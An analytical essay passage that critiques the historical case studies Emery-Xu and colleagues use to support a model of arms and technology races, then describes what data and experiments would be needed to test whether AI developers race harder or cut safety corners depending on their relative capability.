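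Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's nuclear weapons as an example of secrecy preventing a race. South Africa began developing them covertly in 1971, completed the first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and its rivals did not follow. The secrecy was incomplete, because the United States became suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa. The superpowers already had far larger arsenals and no reason to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that South Africa's other rivals did not know how far behind they were. But if those rivals were far behind, the model predicts that they would also have been discouraged from racing had they known about the programme, so the absence of a race does not show that secrecy prevented one.

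The fourth case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries, including technically capable ones such as Argentina and Brazil, hold back because they know they are far behind. But members also receive peaceful nuclear technology in return and risk severe retaliation if they break the treaty. Countries that wanted to keep the option of building weapons could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain North Korea's decision to race by its high enmity, but without a separate measure of enmity, the same explanation would fit any country that raced.

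These cases illustrate the model but cannot test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues knew how each case had turned out when they chose it, and because there is only one case per combination, any other difference between the countries or technologies could explain the result. The cases also describe how fast countries built weapons or satellites, not how much safety they gave up to do so. A proper test would list all comparable races, classify the information and capability gap in each without looking at the outcome, and count failed predictions as well as successful ones.

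Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the Manhattan Project has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. They see this as a race becoming more decisive and therefore more dangerous. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

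### What a test on AI developers would need

A laboratory experiment could test the central prediction more directly than any of these. Experimenters would assign capabilities at random, let players trade safety for speed, and make a disaster hurt everyone. Players would know only their own capability in some races and both capabilities in others. This would show whether more capable players race harder, whether they are safer, and whether disclosure raises the rate of disaster. The players would still be individuals competing for small sums, whereas a developer's decisions also depend on investors, boards and governments.

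Testing whether real developers play monotone strategies requires a measure of capability that doesn't include effort. A model's test scores reflect both its developer's capability and how hard that developer has been racing. A better measure would be the progress a developer makes with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed set of precautions, recorded before it decides how fast to go.

Researchers would also need to record several actions separately, such as spending on training, time spent testing a model before release, and the share of computing power used for safety work, because it may be that only some of these are monotone in a developer's capability.

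Monotone play concerns what the same developer would do at a different level of capability. Rentschler and Turocy could observe each player after many high and low draws, but a developer has released only a few generations of models. Six companies with four major models each would provide only 24 observations, and the companies would still differ in their finances and in how much they worry about danger. The most informative changes in capability would come from outside the race, such as a supplier delivering chips late.

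To learn whether efforts are complements or substitutes, researchers would need to know what each developer believed about its rivals before a surprising release and how it changed its plans afterwards. Public records rarely include either. An evaluator working inside several companies could regularly collect private forecasts of rivals' progress and compare them with later decisions about spending and testing.
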